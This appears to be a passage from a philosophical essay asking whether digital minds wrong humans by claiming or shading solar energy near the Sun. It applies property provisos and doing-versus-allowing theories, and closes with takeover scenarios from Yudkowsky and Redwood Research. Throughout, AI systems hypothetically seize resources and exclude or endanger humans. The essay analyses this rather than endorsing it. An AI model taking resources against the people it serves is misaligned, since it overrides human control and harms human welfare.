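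Spafford concludes that people can appropriate almost no natural resources. Most resources worth claiming are scarce, so someone who has to keep off them loses something. Defenders of property reply that owners improve and protect what they own, which benefits others. But the proviso applies to each person separately, so a claim fails if it leaves even one person worse off. Owning a fishpond may prevent overfishing and so benefit nearly everyone who wants to buy fish for years to come, but someone who wanted fish only for the next few weeks loses. People can also lose bargaining power. If astronomers would have paid Ruth to stay out of the zone, she loses that payment when a claim obliges her to stay out for nothing.

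Finally, an owner can leave someone worse off by giving her permission to use the resource. An explorer claims a waterfall, and a hiker arrives who wants to swim there every morning. She doesn't know that her sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap. She would rather never swim than drink soapy water, so she is better off if the explorer keeps her out. But if the explorer lets her swim just once, the water tastes of soap and she can't swim again, which leaves her worse off than if nobody had claimed the waterfall. Spafford thinks a claim fails if any such pattern of permissions would leave somebody worse off.

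Nearly every claim fails this condition, because an owner could waive all her rights except those that burden other people most. For example, the digital minds could exclude only Ruth and run the zone as a commons for everyone else. Ruth would lose the zone without getting any of the benefits of private ownership.

The plenty case passes Spafford's test. He allows that claims could succeed in a world without scarcity, because nobody would lose anything by staying off one resource if others were just as good. He counts the nearer of two identical resources as scarce, because people would have to travel further to the other, but in the plenty case the neighboring zones are no harder or more expensive to use.

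It seems harsh to reject a claim because of something the owner could do but may never do. An alternative is to recognize a weaker claim that doesn't include the power to choose whom to admit. Spafford replies that on some theories nobody can have a right without the power to waive it, and that rights weak enough to pass his test may be too weak to give libertarians the property they want. But digital minds might not need full property. A right that nobody disturb their working collectors, with a duty to admit all humans on the same terms, would give them most of what they want from the zone. That right would still fail Spafford's test if the collectors left Ruth no room.

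### Benefits that came with the claimant

Spafford's baseline looks surprisingly lenient in Ruth's case. She has 20 units, most of which come from cheaper goods and have nothing to do with the zone. Because she would have had 12 units if digital minds had never existed, the baseline makes the claim appear to leave her 8 units better off.

Spafford changes his test to deal with such cases. Suppose wind blows sand into H's house, and B cleans it up. A few days later, B pours a bucket of sand into the house. H is no worse off than if B had never existed, but B is clearly responsible for the sand there now. So Spafford compares how people fare after the claim with how they would fare if the claimant had never existed but all the costs and benefits she had already brought about remained. If digital minds had already made goods cheaper when they claimed the zone, Ruth would have both the cheaper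 goods and an open zone in the comparison world. Her baseline would rise from 12 to about 30, and the claim would fail.

The order of events then matters. If the digital minds claimed the zone first and made goods cheaper afterwards, the benefits didn't exist when they made the claim, so the baseline might stay at 12. But it is hard to see why claiming first should make the claim easier to justify, and Spafford's example of the toy car left in a patient's chest suggests that it shouldn't. In either order, goods could have become cheaper without the claim, just as the operation could have succeeded without the car.

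The example also shows the danger of treating all digital minds as one claimant. If one firm's digital minds claimed the zone while others made goods cheaper, treating them as one would credit the firm with a benefit that others provided. Without that firm, Ruth would still have had the cheaper goods, and she would have had 30 units if the zone had stayed open, or 18 if the other digital minds had claimed it.

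### The king and the torturer

Even the revised test is problematic when a person's existence makes more difference than their conduct. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a king's younger son who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The king refuses, and his brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a counterexample to the view that people do harm, rather than allow it, whenever the harm would not have happened without them, since the king clearly only lets his brother die.

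Spafford uses the comparison for a different purpose, to decide who is responsible for a loss, and many people would hold the king responsible for letting his brother starve. But the example shows that the comparison can attribute a loss to the wrong cause. Suppose that Ruth has no use for the zone, and that digital minds lower her wages, so that she has 20 units instead of the 25 she would have had if they had never existed. The claim caused none of that loss. The revised test avoids the mistake if her wages fell before the claim, because the comparison world then includes the lower wages. If they fell afterwards, the test would attribute to the claim a loss that competition caused.

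Comparing the claim with a world without the claimant can also excuse too much. Frances Howard-Snyder described an SS officer, Franz, who tortures somebody to death. If Franz had stayed at home or had never existed, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The victim would have died anyway, so on the simple comparison Franz only allowed the death. But Franz killed the victim, and having Hans ready to replace him doesn't make the killing any less wrong.

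Digital minds could easily have replacements who would claim the same resource. If a thousand copies of one mind all plan to claim the zone, whichever gets there first can say that Ruth would have been shut out anyway. By that reasoning, nobody would be responsible for her exclusion, although she would have had the zone if all thousand had left it alone.

In a footnote, Spafford argues that this can't happen with property claims, because we are comparing worlds in which everyone respects everyone else's rights and claims only what the proviso allows. The next copy's claim would also shut Ruth out of an open zone, so it would fail for the same reason as the first. So in the comparison world, nobody owns the zone and Ruth can use it.

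This works for someone who already accepts a strict proviso. On Rothbard's view, the second copy would have had every right to take the zone if the first had not, so Ruth would have had no open zone even if everyone had respected rights. A defender of that view could add that Hans is a bad comparison, since torture is wrong whoever does it. His case shows that someone else's readiness to commit a wrong doesn't excuse committing it oneself. Whether the copies' readiness excuses the first claim depends on whether claiming the zone would be wrong, so the rival baseline can't settle the question by itself.

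### When humans could not get there alone

In the first-claim case, humans would otherwise have used the zone fifty years later. Suppose they could reach it only in spacecraft designed by digital minds. If digital minds had never existed, humans would never have used the zone, so it is no longer clear that they would "otherwise" have used it.

In Spafford's example, if P claims fruit that Q would have eaten, P's claim leaves Q worse off. But if the fruit hung out of Q's reach, Q would have gone without it even if P had never existed, so Q's lack of fruit doesn't count against P's claim. Humans without spacecraft seem to be in this second position.

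The result depends largely on whether and when the digital minds would have helped. If they had already given or sold humans the spacecraft before claiming the zone, the revised test keeps the spacecraft in the comparison world. The case is then like P lending Q a ladder and claiming the fruit while Q is climbing, and the claim deprives Q of the fruit after all. If the digital minds would never have helped, Ruth couldn't have reached the zone even if it had stayed open, so her baseline falls from 30 to 20 and the claim doesn't make her worse off. She may still have a complaint about their refusal to help.

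The hardest case is one where digital minds would have sold humans spacecraft later if they hadn't wanted the zone for themselves. Humans would then have used the zone if digital minds hadn't claimed it, but not if there had been no digital minds. If only the second comparison counts, digital minds who plan to claim the zone have a reason to do so before they teach anyone how to reach it.

Nozick gave the example of a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. He doesn't make others worse off by using the chemicals, because anybody else can get the same ones. Digital minds who design spacecraft and won't sell them are in much the same position. Their claim to the zone is different, because a good zone is harder to replace than the chemicals.

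But if humans can't use the zone without the spacecraft, they may have no more use for the empty zone than patients have for the raw chemicals. Cohen points out that Locke's proviso lets people take what others had no need of in its natural state, even if they need it once somebody has made it useful. He describes a stronger proviso that would let people keep only what nobody else has reason to want even after it has been made useful. The man drinking from Locke's river satisfies it, since nobody needs the water he drank, but the researcher doesn't. Under the stronger proviso, digital minds could not keep all the power they collected in the zone, because Ruth has reason to want it even though she could never have collected it.

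Digital minds might also cause humans to depend on them. If digital minds design better spacecraft than human engineers do, humans may stop designing their own. Fifty years later, humans can't reach the zone without help, but in a world without digital minds they would have kept building spacecraft and reached it. In that case, it is better to compare the claim with a world without digital minds, because that comparison doesn't let them justify the claim by a weakness they caused.

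Jonathan Bennett doubted that such comparisons could clear anyone of responsibility. Even if something bad would have happened without me, I may still have had something to do with it, because I do exist and could have prevented it. On his view, digital minds who refuse to help humans reach the zone still need a reason, even if humans would have been no better off without them. Kamm uses a comparable test to separate killing from letting die by asking whether the victim loses only what he would have had with the agent's help.

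### Losses and missing gains

Ruth now has 20 units, which is a loss of 10 compared with the 30 she would have had with the zone open, or a gain of 10 compared with the 10 she started with. Both descriptions are accurate, but an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggests that the choice of description affects what people think.

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group could choose a plan that would save 200 people, or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that 72% chose to save the 200. Another group had the same choice, described in terms of deaths. They could choose a plan under which 400 people would die, or a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds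 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the plan under which 400 would die.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than missing a gain of the same size, and that wording affects whether they see an outcome as a loss or a missed gain. If 600 lives are at risk, "200 will be saved" leads people to compare the outcome with everyone dying, while "400 will die" leads them to compare the same outcome with everyone living. "Digital minds take the zone that humans would have used" and "digital minds develop a zone that nobody was using" may work the same way. If our sense that doing harm is worse than failing to help comes from this difference in wording, we shouldn't rely on it to judge the digital minds' claim.

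Kamm replied that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't reduce to the distinction between losing something and failing to gain it. In her example, poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone who is unprotected. A driver can get five healthy people to a hospital for anti-venom in time only if she drives over a healthy person blocking the road. It seems wrong to kill him, even to save the five. All six are healthy now and stand to lose their lives, so a greater dislike of losses than of missed gains can't explain why.

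Kamm also argues that the wording doesn't determine the right baseline. She thinks we should ask what would have happened if the agent hadn't intervened, except in cases like the torturer's, where someone else would have brought about the same harm. Colombo objects that this rule already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. The rule also leaves the baseline uncertain in Ruth's case. She would have had 30 units if "not intervening" means not claiming the zone, but 12 if it means having no effect on human life at all. With a second group waiting to claim the zone, Kamm's exception applies, and her rule gives no figure.

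Colombo still thinks that our judgments about doing and allowing harm may be trustworthy in general, even if wording can sway them in borderline cases. On this view, the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm, but it works less well in cases that are unusual or described in little detail. Holding somebody's head under water is a familiar case that needs little more description. Claiming a part of space fifty years before anyone else would have got there is unusual, and that description leaves out whether humans could have made the journey alone, whether a rival was waiting, and what the digital minds would have built without the claim.

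## Whether denying someone an unowned resource is doing or allowing harm

If a claim leaves humans worse off than the right baseline, the digital minds may have done that harm or only allowed it. Many people think doing harm needs a much stronger justification than allowing it.

The three cases are easier to compare if the loss is the same in each: a town that heats its homes with electricity runs short in a hard winter, and some people die of cold. In the shading case, the town runs short because collectors built for digital minds block the light to its solar panels. In the first-claim case, humans would have built a collector near the Sun to supply the town, but don't because digital minds have claimed the zone. In the exclusion case, humans take their collector to an empty part of the zone, and the digital minds drive them off.

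Philosophers developed their accounts of doing and allowing harm mostly with examples involving boulders, nets and respirators. The verdicts below about the town apply those accounts to cases these philosophers weren't discussing, and they might not accept the verdicts.

### Taking away a safety net

In all three cases, people die of cold after digital minds take away, or keep from them, the power that would have protected them. The closest examples in the literature involve removing protection. Jeff McMahan imagines someone jumping from a burning building. A firefighter has put a self-standing net underneath, but the jumper's enemy removes it, and the jumper dies. The enemy seems to have killed him. If the firefighter himself moves the net to catch people jumping from another building, he seems only to have let the first jumper die.

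The difference might come from the enemy's malice, so *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes two cases with the same motive. In both, a man takes the net from under the jumper because he needs it to save his wife, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. If the net is his own, he is only refusing to let the jumper use it, which seems permissible. If it is the jumper's, he seems to do harm and to act wrongly.

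Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, reaches the same result with an example about a car. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he drives to the hospital at once. A boulder is rolling toward Victor, who can't move, and a parked car is blocking its path. If Bob drives the car away, he only allows Victor's death if the car is his own, but he does harm if it is Victor's.

Unlike the nets and cars, the sunlight and the zone have no owners. This makes no difference if the distinction between doing and allowing harm depends only on what the agent did. If it depends on who the protection belonged to, we need another rule for things that belong to nobody.

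### Accounts that don't depend on ownership

Philippa Foot thought that whether an agent does or allows harm depends on the agent's relation to the sequence of events that leads to it. Someone who starts a harmful sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who fails to step in only allows harm, as does someone who removes an obstacle that would have stopped the sequence, which Foot called enabling. On this account, the shading case looks like allowing, because the winter would have come anyway and the digital minds removed the panels' protection against the cold. In the first-claim case, they stopped that protection from ever existing, which also seems to be allowing.

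It isn't obvious that the cold was already threatening the town, though. Warren Quinn described a man who usually refuels his aged neighbor's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbor dies. The man only let him die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbor was in danger before the man left. Samuel Rickless, who agrees with Foot that removing a barrier is always allowing, replies that the neighbor was in danger, because the weather was getting worse and he was vulnerable to cold. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests that what matters is whether the threat was suitably independent of the agent, not when it began. The winter seems to be independent in this way.

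A farm is a harder case. Rickless thinks that someone who opens the trapdoor of a gallows does harm, because nothing was already threatening the man standing on it. A field of wheat in full sun also seems to be under no threat. If the threat begins only when the collectors arrive, then the collectors start the harmful sequence, and even Rickless should say that the digital minds do harm.

Rickless also has to explain why the enemy who takes the net seems to be a killer. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment, and that a passerby who moved the net to save five others would only be letting the jumper die. But this doesn't explain the case of the man saving his wife, where the motive stays the same but the verdict seems to depend on who owns the net.

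For Quinn, an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows it if that contribution is a failure to act. Putting a collector in front of the town's panels, claiming a zone, and driving people out of it are all actions, so the digital minds do harm in all three cases. Quinn said that his account might need special amendments for people who withdraw aid, but he never explained them. These amendments probably wouldn't help the digital minds, who weren't giving the town any aid to withdraw.

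Quinn also thought that people can kill without acting. Someone on a train sees a person tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but lets it run because he wants it to take him to his destination. The train's movement then counts as his own doing, so he kills the person. If he had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had, he would only be letting the person die. Suppose a collector accidentally drifts in front of the town's panels. On this view, digital minds that leave it there because they want the light would be doing harm. If they left it only because they lacked the fuel to move it, and would be glad for humans to move it, they would be allowing harm.

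On Jonathan Bennett's test, an agent allows a harm if most of the ways the agent could have moved would have led to it, and otherwise does the harm. Nearly everything the digital minds could have done instead of claiming the zone would have left it open, so they do harm in the first-claim case. They also do harm when they shade the panels or drive humans off. Bennett describes someone who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest. If he keeps still she will suffocate, but any movement would let her breathe, so he does harm by keeping still. Similarly, if almost any change of course would clear the drifting collector from the panels, leaving it there is doing harm, whatever the digital minds want. Quinn's test gives a different result for the collector.

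Howard-Snyder objects to this test with a case much like her example of the torturer. If a second killer is ready to act whenever the first hesitates, most of what the first could have done would still have led to the death, so on Bennett's test the first killer only allows the death. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* attributes this result to the assumption that an agent does harm only if they make the difference to whether it happens. Without that assumption, digital minds that claim the zone could be doing harm even if another group was about to claim it. Bennett's test is also hard to apply to digital minds because it counts bodily movements, and a digital mind may have no body. We could instead count the commands it might send, but it isn't clear when two commands are different.

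Bennett doesn't think the distinction matters morally. He suggests that killing seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. If he is right, what matters is how hard it would be for the digital minds to leave the zone alone. That might be easy if they wanted the zone for extra copies, but very hard if they needed it to keep running.

These accounts have trouble with harms that the agent has already set in motion. Suppose digital minds launch collectors that will shade the town's panels in ten years, and could still turn them aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem, discussed by Nathan Hanna, in which someone has poisoned a teapot and could still warn the person who will drink from it. Failing to warn him isn't a second poisoning, but it seems worse than letting a stranger die, since the poisoner should apparently warn him even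 if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. By the same reasoning, the digital minds should turn their collectors aside even if the same fuel could save five other towns from a winter the digital minds didn't cause. But Hanna doesn't think preventing one's own past harm is as important as not doing new harm. The poisoner may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea.

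### Enabling as a third category

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think that enabling is neither doing nor allowing. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, sets out their view with three cases. In each, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill:

- Sue pushes the cart.
- The cart is already rolling, and Sue could stop it by putting a rock in its path but doesn't.
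- A rock would have stopped the cart, but Sue removes it.

Sue does harm by pushing the cart, because she acts and a complete causal process connects her action to Bill. She allows harm when she doesn't use the rock, because she doesn't act and no such process connects her to Bill. When she removes the rock, she acts but no complete process connects her to Bill, so Barry and Øverland say she enables the harm. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than they must to avoid doing it.

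The digital minds seem to enable the deaths from cold in all three cases. When they shade the panels, they stop energy from reaching the town but send nothing there. Suppose they would have to give up as much as 10 units of energy to avoid allowing a harm of this size and as much as 100 to avoid doing it, with the limit for enabling somewhere in between. If leaving the light alone meant giving up 5 units, they would have to leave it alone however we classified the shading. If it meant giving up 200, they would not have to. The classification matters only when they would give up between 10 and 100 units.

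Barry and Øverland understand a causal process as a transfer or release of energy, at least in simple cases, which fits a moving cart better than a claim to a resource. Woollard points out that a registrar marrying a couple, a bank transfer and a new law can also be steps in an unbroken sequence. A claim to a zone is more like a new law than a physical push. If the digital minds announce a claim and human engineers cancel their own collector because of it, the sequence from claim to cancellation may be unbroken, although no energy passes between them.

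The engineers' decision to cancel could be said to break the sequence, but it isn't an independent choice if they cancel only because the digital minds would attack their ships. In her 2013 article, Woollard accepts that we don't usually say someone has done a harm that came about wholly through another person's independent will. But Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, although someone else swung the axe, because he was obeying Elizabeth's order.

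Barry and Øverland support their third category with experiments they ran with Matthew Lindauer, published in 2014. Some participants classified removing a barrier as doing harm, and others as allowing it. Barry and Øverland add that people are much more likely to say that Sue does harm by removing the rock if she knows Bill will be badly injured and could easily have left it there. They think our judgment that pushing the cart is doing harm doesn't depend on such facts.

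The experiments give some support to a third category, but people may also disagree because a case falls on the border between two categories. Woollard asks whether they would disagree in the same way about Bob driving off in Victor's car. If they all thought he did harm, removing a barrier wouldn't be a single kind of case. Experiments that varied who owned the rock, and included a rock nobody owned, would tell us more about the digital minds' claim. In 2008, Fiery Cushman and colleagues argued from experiments that people's moral opinions affect whether they describe conduct as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks the digital minds' claim is wrong may therefore be more inclined to call it doing harm, which would make that description poor evidence that the claim is wrong.

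### Whose protection it was

On McMahan's own account, someone who removes protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs further effort from them or isn't working yet. So the benefactor who cancels a payment to a starving child merely allows his death, since the money was hers and hadn't yet reached him.

Since the digital minds didn't provide the sunlight, they do harm by shading the panels. If they had been sending the town power from their own collectors, and had to keep working to send it, they would only allow harm by stopping. Woollard thinks that withdrawing aid only allows harm even when the aid needs no further effort. She imagines a bank account that has automatically paid its interest to a village for over a year. The owner only allows harm by taking the money back, although she may owe the villagers notice because they have come to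 rely on it. The digital minds might owe the town similar notice.

McMahan's account, taken literally, implies that the digital minds also do harm in the first-claim case. He classifies removing protection as allowing harm only when the agent provided the protection, and the digital minds didn't provide the zone. But his account is about withdrawing aid, and in this case there was no aid to withdraw.

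Woollard's account has a rule for things that nobody owns. She thinks an agent does harm if a fact about the agent's behavior is part of the sequence that leads to the harm. The absence of a barrier is usually only a background condition, so removing a barrier is usually allowing harm. If the barrier belonged to the victim, however, its absence is part of the sequence, and removing it is doing harm. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, reports that Woollard's book of that year extends this to barriers that a third party authorized to protect the victim, and to barriers on which the victim has a claim that isn't based on need. In one of Woollard's examples, a car with someone inside is rolling toward a cliff, and a man moves a rock that would have stopped it. He allows the death if the rock is just lying there, but he does harm if the victim owns the rock and put it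 there as protection.

She explains in an endnote to the 2013 article how the rule applies to unowned things. An unclaimed natural resource counts as the victim's if the victim is obviously using it, and otherwise as the agent's. The town is obviously using the light that falls on its panels, so the digital minds do harm by blocking it. Nobody is using the zone when the digital minds claim it, so they only allow harm. For this purpose the zone counts as theirs even before they claim it, and they would still only be allowing harm if their claim turned out to be invalid.

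Woollard has another reason to think that shading the panels is doing harm. In her book, she argues that an absence can be part of a harmful sequence if it goes against what people normally take for granted. If Smith puts on an oxygen mask, walks into Jones's house and removes all the oxygen, he kills Jones. People take daylight for granted too. Blair objects that in a war where bombs that use up oxygen were common, nobody would be surprised when the victims suffocated, but the person who set off such a bomb would still be killing them. Similarly, if collectors dimmed the Sun every year, people would stop taking sunlight for granted, but that shouldn't make it easier to justify the next collector. The town's use of the light is a better reason to think the shading is doing harm, since it doesn't depend on what people expect.

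Woollard's defense of the distinction also seems to have less force when nobody owns the resource. She argues that a car or a body really belongs to someone only if others may not damage it whenever that would be best overall, or demand to use it whenever they need it more. The rule against doing harm provides the first protection, and the permission to allow harm provides the second. Claiming the zone doesn't damage anything that belongs to the humans. But the digital minds aren't just refusing to share something of their own, as Bob is with his car, because a duty to leave the zone alone wouldn't require them to let the humans use anything of theirs.

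If neither side can appeal to ownership, only how much each would gain or lose seems to matter. Woollard says something similar about a rare tree. A tree has no belongings, so the only reason not to destroy it is that its loss would be bad, and it is permissible to destroy one such tree to save several. She also says in an endnote that removing a naturally occurring barrier doesn't intrude on the victim, and so isn't subject to the strong constraint on doing harm. If the same is true of claiming an empty zone, supporting 120 million digital minds could justify the loss to a million humans. This goes beyond what Woollard says, and humans differ from trees because the cold damages bodies that belong to them. But it shows how the digital minds' claim could be easier to justify if they only allow harm.

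Matthew Hanser distinguishes preventing people from being saved from both killing them and letting them die. He thinks it is no worse than letting them die, other things being equal, but worse if the resource they need doesn't belong to the agent. The digital minds don't own the sunlight, or the zone when they claim it, so on a literal reading both cases are worse than letting people die. But if using somebody else's net is worse than using one's own because it wrongs the owner, that reason may not apply to a resource nobody owns. Hanser's category also requires that the victims would otherwise have been saved, so it covers the first-claim case only if humans would have built the collector and sent the power to the town.

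Timothy Hall thinks that the moral status of what he calls denials of resources depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Ordinary cases of doing and allowing harm don't depend on this in the same way. For example, pushing a boulder onto someone is hard to justify no matter who owns the boulder. Hall also thinks that the constraint on doing harm comes from personal rights that people have before there is any political order, but that the rules about denying resources don't come from these rights.

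On Hall's view, we can't use the distinction between doing and allowing harm to avoid the dispute about property, because Rothbard, defenders of a strict proviso and left-libertarians disagree about who has a right to the zone. Hall's claim about political order may also help people who agree with Kant that only a shared law can settle who owns the zone, because without one, perhaps neither side has a right the other must respect.

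Kamm's test is whether the victim loses only what he would have had with the agent's help. She thinks letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing because it meets this test, and also because the alternative is to interfere with the agent. Some killings share both features, and she thinks these are morally equivalent to letting die. The town had its sunlight without help from the digital minds, so blocking it has neither feature and is as hard to justify as an ordinary killing.

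The humans in the first-claim case would also have got their power without help, if they could have reached the zone in their own spacecraft. The digital minds would only have had to leave it empty. So Kamm's view seems stricter about the first claim than Woollard's. If humans could have reached the zone only in spacecraft supplied by digital minds, they would lose only what that help would have given them, and the claim would be more like letting die. A defender of the digital minds could add that Kamm bases her view on people's stronger claim to what they already *have* independently of the agent, whereas the humans would have had the zone but didn't have it yet.

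### A resource that nobody has reached

Most of these accounts are about protection that is already in place, such as a net or a respirator, but in the first-claim case there is nothing to remove. Woollard also discusses preventing protection from coming into existence, and considers whether rich countries contribute to global poverty by negotiating unfavorable trade agreements. If they do so by stopping a barrier to poverty from forming, she thinks we need to know who had a claim to the barrier for reasons other than need. The rich countries' conduct is more like doing harm if the poor had such a claim, and more like allowing harm if the rich countries did. This doesn't cover cases where neither had one, as may be true of the zone.

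Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing and Allowing Harm* gives an example close to denying someone an unowned resource. Peter is the only person who knows about a pocket of air in a cave on Mars. His enemy Paul is trapped in the cave with no oxygen left in his space suit, and Peter sucks out the air with a machine. Peter seems clearly to kill Paul, although people don't expect to find air on Mars. This challenges Woollard's view about what people take for granted, but she could answer that the air counts as Paul's because he is obviously using it.

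Suppose that Paul is still walking toward the cave, with just enough oxygen to reach it, and Peter empties the cave of air before Paul arrives. Paul isn't using the air yet, so according to Woollard's endnote it counts as Peter's, and Peter only allows Paul to die. That is hard to believe. Rickless would say that Peter's malice is misleading us. So suppose that Peter has no oxygen left either, and uses up the air to stay alive. Then he seems to do nothing wrong, since he got there first and needed the air.

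In both versions Paul hasn't reached the air and nobody owns it, but our judgments differ. Those judgments seem to depend on whether Peter needs the air and whether he knows what Paul will lose. Need and knowledge affect whether Peter's conduct is justified, but they don't show whether he does harm or allows it. Barry and Øverland describe a similar pattern in people's judgments about Sue and the rock. When nobody has reached a resource yet, we may do better to ask about need and knowledge directly.

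Digital minds that need the zone to keep running are like Peter when he has no oxygen. Those that claim it to leave humans dependent on them are like Peter when he empties the cave out of hatred. Those that want it to run more copies are somewhere in between, and they may not know which humans would have come or what those humans would have lost. But Peter knows that Paul will die within the hour, whereas digital minds that claim a zone fifty years before the town needs it may reasonably expect the town to find another source of power. That excuse weakens as the date approaches and the town finds none.

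### Keeping humans out by force

In the exclusion case, the deaths in the town are a separate harm from any injuries to the crews. For Foot and Rickless, the digital minds only allow those deaths, because they prevent the town's rescue from cold that they didn't cause. But they might still be responsible for an attack that was wrong in itself and led to the deaths.

Woollard's account suggests that the first-claim and exclusion cases differ. In the exclusion case, humans have brought their own collector. If the digital minds push it away, their interference with the humans' property leaves the zone without the humans' own protection, and that absence can be part of the harmful sequence. The digital minds would then do harm to the town as well as to the crews.

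This would change if the digital minds owned the zone. In a case of McMahan's, which Woollard discusses, a man who will be disfigured without an expensive operation takes a rich man's wallet to pay for it. The owner chases him and takes it back. The owner has acted, and may have used some force, but he only allows the disfigurement. If the digital minds owned the zone, sending the collector away might similarly be taking back what was theirs. So the verdict depends on whether the claim was valid in the exclusion case, but not in the first-claim case.

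States that turn refugees away are a real example of keeping people out, and many writers compare them to a bystander who could rescue a stranger. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Refugees* questions whether Western states are innocent bystanders, given some of their responses to refugees. Digital minds that stayed in their own part of the zone and ignored a distress call would be bystanders. If they patrolled the empty parts and turned ships back, they would be doing more than failing to rescue. But a state usually has a recognized territory, which makes its right to exclude people easier to defend than the digital minds' right to keep humans out of empty space.

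### Comparing the verdicts

The table covers only the deaths from cold in the town, not injuries to the crews. It assumes nobody else was about to claim the zone. Each verdict comes from applying the account.

| Account | Shading case | First-claim case | Exclusion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Rickless | Allowing, if the cold was already a threat | Allowing | Allowing |
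| Quinn | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Bennett | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling |
| McMahan | Doing | Doing on a literal reading | Doing |
| Woollard | Doing | Allowing | Doing, unless the digital minds own the zone |
| Hanser | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing on a literal reading | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing unless the digital minds own the zone |
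| Hall | Depends on who has a right to the light | Depends on who has a right to the zone | Depends on who has a right to the zone |
| Kamm | Like doing | Like doing if humans could have got there alone, otherwise like allowing | Like doing if humans got there alone |

Only Hall's account could make the first claim harder to justify than shading the panels, and only if humans had a better right to the empty zone than the town had to its sunlight. The accounts disagree most about the first claim, which Foot, Rickless and Woollard classify as allowing harm and Quinn and Bennett classify as doing harm. If humans had obviously been using the zone, Woollard's verdict would change but Foot's would not. Anyone who accepts Woollard's or Hall's account therefore needs to know what counts as using a natural resource, and whether using one gives people a right to keep using it.

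## Resources already in use and resources humans have not yet reached

Most people would think it worse for digital minds to dim the light on a farm than to claim an empty zone that humans would have used fifty years later. Yet the two losses can be the same size, for example if either act leaves a million people with 10 units less income a year. Pointing out that the farmers lose something they have, while the others lose something they would have had, doesn't explain why the difference should matter. The explanation may be that people who use a resource usually also depend on it, have worked for it and have had no time to prepare for losing it. If so, the difference should shrink when none of this is true of the present users, or when it is true of people who haven't reached a resource yet.

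### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines in all directions, so at Earth's distance, *d*, its light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius. Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

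A swarm of collectors could in principle take nearly all the sunlight that misses Earth and leave Earth's own light alone. The swarm would need a gap facing Earth. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth and its whole face lights our day, a gap halfway between the two would have to be about 700,000 km across. It would let through about one part in 180,000 of the Sun's light, some 12,000 times as much as Earth receives. Collectors farther out could catch most of the surplus, so the amount of light given up to spare Earth would depend on how the digital minds arranged the swarm.

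A swarm could also dim Earth unintentionally. If collectors covered 1% of the Sun's face as seen from Earth, Earth would get 1% less light. In a 2000 climate-model study, Govindasamy and Caldeira found that cutting sunlight by 1.8% roughly cancelled the warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The usual best estimate of that warming is 3°C. If cooling scales in proportion, a 1% dimming would eventually cool the planet by about 1.7°C and a 2% dimming by about 3.3°C. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the planet was only about 6°C colder than before industrialization. Some waste heat from the collectors would reach Earth and reduce the cooling, but plants couldn't use it for photosynthesis.

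Much smaller changes can ruin harvests. Tambora's 1815 eruption cooled the planet by roughly half a degree, and crops failed the next summer in parts of Europe and North America. But if greenhouse gases had overheated the planet, a slight dimming might leave many farmers better off. Whether the shading harms them would then depend on the baseline, as it does for Ruth.

### Whether a small share is cheap to leave

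Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so big. He was answering an argument sometimes made by people who aren't worried about superintelligences. His essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 out of Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. A superintelligence that wanted energy would have slightly less if it let Earth's share of sunlight through, so it would do so only if it cared about something there.

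Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could buy the sunlight they need. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this assumes that both go on existing. It doesn't show that human work would be worth more to a superintelligence than the sunlight that keeps the workers alive. Horses could still do some work after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth the price of their hay.

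Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason at all to keep humans alive, their industrial expansion would kill everyone. But a very weak reason might be enough to prevent this, because preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach, which include other stars. Redwood guesses that there is about an 85% chance that such systems would have at least a weak reason, and a 20% chance that a weak reason wouldn't be enough, for instance because the systems were impatient or were racing one another for resources. This gives roughly a 70% chance that weak reasons exist and suffice. Redwood acknowledges that these numbers are speculative, and they leave out people who might die during the takeover itself.

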